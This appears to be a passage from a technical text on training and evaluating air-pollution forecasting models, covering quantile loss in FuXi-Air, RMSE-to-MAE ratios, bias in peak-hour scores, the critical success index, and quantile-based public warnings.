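Quantile loss is the other obvious remedy. In *FuXi-Air*, Geng, Fan and colleagues (2025) used it to train a 72-hour forecaster of six pollutants in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, hoping to capture the risk of severe pollution. They still suspect that the model underestimates heavy pollution episodes in Beijing. The table gives the model's errors for Beijing on the third day of the forecast, in micrograms per cubic metre.

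| Pollutant | MAE | RMSE | RMSE divided by MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 20.6 | 27.3 | 1.3 |
| PM2.5 | 18.1 | 27.2 | 1.5 |
| PM10 | 34.7 | 87.3 | 2.5 |

If the errors were normally distributed, the ratio of RMSE to MAE would be 1.25. The ratio for ozone is close to that, but the ratio for PM10 is 2.5, which means that a few very large errors account for much of the RMSE. Geng and colleagues point to dust storms and pollution carried in from other regions.

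These scores measure the accuracy of a single forecast value for each hour, presumably the median. Adding a 0.9 quantile output doesn't raise the median, so the scores don't show that quantile loss failed. The upper quantile has to be used as a separate warning. In the PM2.5 example, the median is 20 and the 0.95 quantile is 200, from which a health agency can conclude that the day will probably be clean but that severe pollution is a real possibility.

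### Scoring polluted hours fairly

A separate score for peaks is easy to misread. If researchers select the hours in which pollution turned out to be high, even a perfect mean forecast will look too low on average, because it also accounts for the possibility that pollution would stay normal. In the PM2.5 example, the squared-loss forecast of 38 is the correct mean, yet it is 162 too low on every polluted day, while a constant forecast of 200 has no error on those days.

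*AirMPA*, a global pollution forecaster, uses two peak scores that show the problem and a partial solution. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AirMPA*, trained it with a smoothed absolute loss and a term for spatial structure, then added a training stage aimed at high concentrations. One of their scores is the RMSE over places where the observed value is in the top 10%. On its own, this score rewards forecasts that are always high. The other is the critical success index:

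CSI = hits / (hits + false alarms + misses)

Suppose 10 days out of 100 are polluted. A forecaster who predicts pollution every day has 10 hits, 90 false alarms and no misses, so the CSI is 0.10. A forecaster who correctly predicts six of the polluted days, with three false alarms, has a CSI of 6/13, or 0.46. Xie and Mallick's congestion scores need the same care, because they also cover only times chosen by the observed traffic. Their overall scores provide a check and show how much accuracy was lost in ordinary traffic by using balanced squared loss.

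For public warnings, a quantile forecast avoids much of this difficulty. Air quality warnings usually depend on whether PM2.5 or PM10 exceeds a fixed limit. An agency that wants to warn people whenever the chance of exceeding the limit is above 5% can issue a warning when the forecast 0.95 quantile is above the limit. It can then check the quantile forecasts against all later days, including those when the air stayed clean.
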